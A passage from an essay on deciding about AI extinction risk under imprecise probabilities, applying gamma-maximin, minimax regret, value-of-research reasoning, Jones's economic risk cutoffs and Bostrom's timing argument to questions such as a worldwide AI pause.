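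Such a person may prefer gamma-maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. The worst figures in Clara's table are 84 with the precaution and 90 without it, so she takes the precaution. This rule also gets her out of trouble with Elga's two bets. But only the top of her range affects her choice here. If the range ran from 0 to 61 percent, the worst figures would be 60.8 and 61, and she would still spend the 12 units. Troffaes adds that the rule usually picks out a single option even for someone in complete ignorance, so a definite answer doesn't show that the person using it knows much.

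The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the worst result against the best. If Clara gives the worst result a weight of w and the best a weight of 1 − w, the precaution scores 84w + 20(1 − w) and doing without it scores 90w + 10(1 − w). Lower scores are better, so she takes the precaution if w is above 62.5 percent.

Clara can't work out what w should be from the evidence about AI. She declined to name a probability, but in this example choosing w amounts to choosing one. A weight of 62.5 percent on the worst case has the same effect as a credence of 60 percent, and equal weights have the same effect as Ana's credence of 50 percent.

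Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best. If the chance is really 10 percent, taking the precaution leaves Clara 10 units worse off than doing without it. If the chance is really 90 percent, doing without it leaves her 6 units worse off than taking it. Her greatest possible regret is 10 units if she takes the precaution and 6 if she doesn't, so she does without it, whereas under gamma-maximin she takes it.

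Critics of minimax regret point out that adding an option Clara would never take can reverse her choice. Suppose someone proposes a drastic measure that costs 33 units and halves the risk, with an expected loss of 38 if the initial risk is 10 percent and 78 if it is 90 percent. The greatest regret from doing nothing rises to 12, because at 90 percent the drastic measure would have been 12 units better. The ordinary precaution still has a greatest regret of 10, and the drastic measure has one of 28, so Clara switches to the ordinary precaution.

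Philosophers are still looking for a better rule, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* describes the lack of a plausible one as a pressing challenge for anyone who represents beliefs with sets of probabilities. Until they find one, an expert who reports a range leaves part of the decision to whoever uses it. That may be good in a democracy, because experts can say that the evidence fits anything from 10 to 90 percent and elected politicians can decide how cautious to be. An expert who turns the range into "fifty" makes that choice for them, probably without meaning to.

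### What a study is worth

The minister could also pay for research before deciding. Suppose two advisers both say fifty percent and both oppose the 12-unit precaution. The first has only begun to look into the subject, and expects a proposed study to move the figure to 10 or 90 percent with equal chances. If it moves to 10, the government does without the precaution, as it would have done anyway. If it moves to 90, the government takes the precaution and cuts its expected loss from 90 to 84. The study is therefore worth

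½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 units.

The second adviser has studied the subject for years and expects the same study to move the figure only to 49 or 51 percent. Both are below 60, so the government would do the same thing whatever the result, and on this adviser's estimates the study is worth nothing.

With the 1-unit precaution, the first adviser should see no value in the study either, because the government would act at both 10 and 90 percent. The study has value only if its possible results lie on both sides of the threshold. The resilience of a "fifty" therefore makes no difference to the choice between acting now and never acting, but it can affect whether to look for more evidence first.

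The minister has lost nothing by waiting so far, because the 12-unit precaution wasn't worth taking at 50 percent. Suppose the precaution costs 8 units instead, which lowers the threshold for taking it to 40 percent. Acting now then gains 2 units on average. Waiting for the first adviser's study gains 10 units if the result is 90 percent and nothing if it is 10 percent, for an average of 5. The government should therefore wait, as long as the result comes in time.

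If there is a chance q that the result comes too late to act on, waiting is worth only 5 × (1 − q) units. That is more than 2 units when q is below 60 percent. Above that, the government should take the precaution now, even though it may prove unnecessary.

A study may also have to settle the question long before the danger arrives. *stop ai now* compares halting AI development to braking a train. The United States government would have to decide to stop, then reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then the rest of the world would have to join. If those negotiations took three years, a study that settled the question two years before the danger would be too late.

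Governments can sometimes avoid the choice by acting first and reconsidering later. Suppose the government could recover half of the 8 units by cancelling the precaution after a timely result of 10 percent. Acting now would then gain 3 − q units, and waiting would be better only if q were below 50 percent. A precaution that governments can easily reverse is therefore worth taking on weaker evidence.

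### Irving, Christiano and Gowers

Irving wants a pause in AI development now, although he doesn't claim that his fifty percent is precise. "We will have to act despite the uncertainty," he writes. This is a good argument, even with an imprecise estimate, if a pause would do more good than harm at every figure he considers reasonable. If a pause would remove half the risk, and the lowest figure he would accept is 10 percent, then it would prevent an expected harm at least a twentieth as large as the catastrophe itself, which is enormous if the catastrophe is the death of everyone. Someone who opposes the pause would have to argue that it would do more harm than that, that it would remove less of the risk, or that figures well below 10 percent are reasonable too.

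He expects the main disagreements to outlast the chance to change course, so q in the example would be close to 100 percent and there would be almost nothing to gain by waiting. He also advises people not to let urgent discussions turn into "thorny disputes". That makes sense when the dispute is over whether the risk is 40 or 60 percent, but not when it is over whether a pause would reduce the risk, because the case for a pause depends on that.

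Christiano said in an online discussion of his estimates that it matters whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10, 50 or 90 percent, but that the answer makes little difference to his personal priorities. Part of his reason was that people would probably fare badly in a world run by AI systems that care little about them, even if they survived. The threshold formula provides another possible reason. A researcher who devotes a career to the problem gives up little compared with the stakes, so if the work does any good, all three figures are probably far above the threshold. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a government considering a worldwide pause, because the world would give up vastly more and the threshold could easily be between 10 and 90 percent.

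After Tsimerman set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, he asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted, although he was neither an expert nor as concerned as Tsimerman. He explains that he didn't know how much he should worry, and that with stakes this high he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem.

This is the value-of-research argument applied to a person's time. Joining a panel takes little time, and someone whose view might change a lot has more to learn from it than someone whose view is settled. "I don't know" is therefore a better reason to join than a firm fifty percent would be. By itself, though, it supports only studying the danger, not any particular measure against it. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety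 than the mathematicians' work.

Gowers also gives a reason people avoid finding out how large the risk is. He had resisted thinking about extinction because he feared it would force moral responsibilities on him. He wondered how he could face his one-year-old grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. A free study could never make the minister in the examples above worse off, but learning the answer is a burden for someone who would feel obliged to change their life at 30 percent and not at 3. Such a person can find it comfortable to settle for a vague "fifty-fifty".

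### Jones's cutoffs

The costs in the examples so far are invented. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives thresholds from standard economic assumptions about what people value. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would make people much richer but carries a one-time chance, δ, of killing everyone. Using it is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without it.

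The highest acceptable risk is therefore

cutoff = 1 − (value without AI / value with AI).

For someone to accept a fifty percent chance of extinction, the future with successful AI would have to be at least twice as good as the future without it.

How much better it would be depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

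Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or, in an extreme case that economists call a singularity, consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
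|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth a 10 percent risk of extinction, because it can only raise people's utility to a ceiling. Longer lives raise the highest acceptable risk much more, because they give people more of what extinction would take away.

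If γ is 2 or 3, Ana would reject the AI in every row. Clara would also reject it if it didn't affect the death rate, because all her figures are above 7.1 percent. If the AI halved the death rate, the cutoff would fall inside her range, and she would need one of the rules for split ranges. Near γ = 1, Ana would accept the AI in every row except the first.

The cutoffs also depend on how much weight we give future people. In the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2, giving them more weight lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because a great many future people would live longer. Even Clara's highest figure is below 91.2 percent. To predict whether Ana would use the AI, we need to know her views on medicine, wealth and future generations as well as her exact p(doom).

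In a simpler model, Jones supposes that AI brings 10 percent growth but adds a constant risk of extinction each year it is used. With γ at 1 and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and gives them a one in three chance of dying out. At 2 percent a year, the best choice is never to use it. With γ at 2 and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Jones says the yearly risks are made up and only illustrate the trade-off.

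These are choices between using AI and giving it up, without the option of making it safer first. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses for safety work and economic growth from other sources, and finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider range of scenarios and reach more cautious conclusions. Under what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour if some risk of extinction remains.

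A second question is how much to spend on safety if companies are going to build the AI anyway. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Money may not remove the risk. In the baseline case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent over about a decade, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. A year's worth of GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent.

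The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it. With the other baseline assumptions, Jones's approximate formula gives zero when the risk is below about a third of one percent. In 10 million simulations with initial risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

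None of this counts the lives of future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to the distant future, justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

In Jones's model, a higher risk never lowers the best amount of spending, and Clara's lowest figure is ten times the baseline risk. She and Ana should therefore both support a large safety budget if they accept the model's other assumptions. The weakest of these is how effective the spending would be. Nobody has evidence that a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, or that safety researchers could usefully spend even 1 percent of GDP. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, a 1 percent risk would justify no spending, by the same approximate formula.

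### Precautions with dangers of their own

A precaution can also create risks. If it adds a chance s of some equally bad outcome, it is worth taking only when

p > (C + sL) / (rL).

For the 1-unit precaution, an added risk of 3 percentage points raises the threshold from 5 to 20 percent. Ana still supports it, but Clara is now split. An added risk of 10 points raises the threshold to 55 percent, and Ana now opposes it too.

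Critics of a worldwide pause in AI development worry that the powerful institutions needed to enforce a ban on research might become a permanent tyranny. They also worry that a pause meant to be short could last indefinitely, as bans on other technologies have.

Delay costs lives too, if AI would otherwise have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without it, since about 170,000 people die every day. In the simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

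(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent.

By this standard, Ana and Clara should both favour launching. But at the cutoff, everyone almost certainly dies at once, and a 3 percent chance of an extremely long life keeps average life expectancy up. The result also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, the medium rate in Bostrom's later models, and face a constant yearly risk of death, the cutoff in this simple choice falls to about 44 percent. Ana would then oppose launching, and Clara would be split again. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 percent even without discounting.

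Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. The later models also allow for safety research during a delay, and in many of them the best plan is to move quickly until the AI is capable enough, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom seems clearly right on the narrower point that a pause can do harm, because a badly timed one might use up people's patience before the dangerous systems exist.

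The economist Robin Hanson has a different objection, that people can't design good controls for failures they haven't seen. Reason (2023) quotes him asking why anyone would try "before we know much about those failure modes". The magazine agreed, and praised OpenAI for learning by trial and error. This argument for waiting works if early failures are small enough to learn from and leave time to respond. Growiec and Prettner deny that this holds for an AI capable of taking control, because people would get no second attempt. Irving's timescale of two to ten years also leaves much less time to wait than people thought they had in 2023.

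These objections are strongest against someone whose "fifty" only means "I don't know". Suppose this person argues that because catastrophe is fifty-fifty, any precaution with a threshold below 50 percent is worth taking, including a worldwide ban on AI research. An opponent can ask how likely it is that enforcing the ban would lead to a permanent tyranny. If the person has no idea and answers "fifty-fifty" again, then by their own estimates the ban adds at least as much risk as it removes, even if it works perfectly. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to explain why tyranny is less likely than catastrophe, which requires knowing something about both.

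Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify their restrictions is therefore reasonable when a measure is costly or dangerous and the only argument for it is a default number. It gives much less reason to oppose precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to do harm. Safety tests and a panel of mathematicians may be precautions of this kind.
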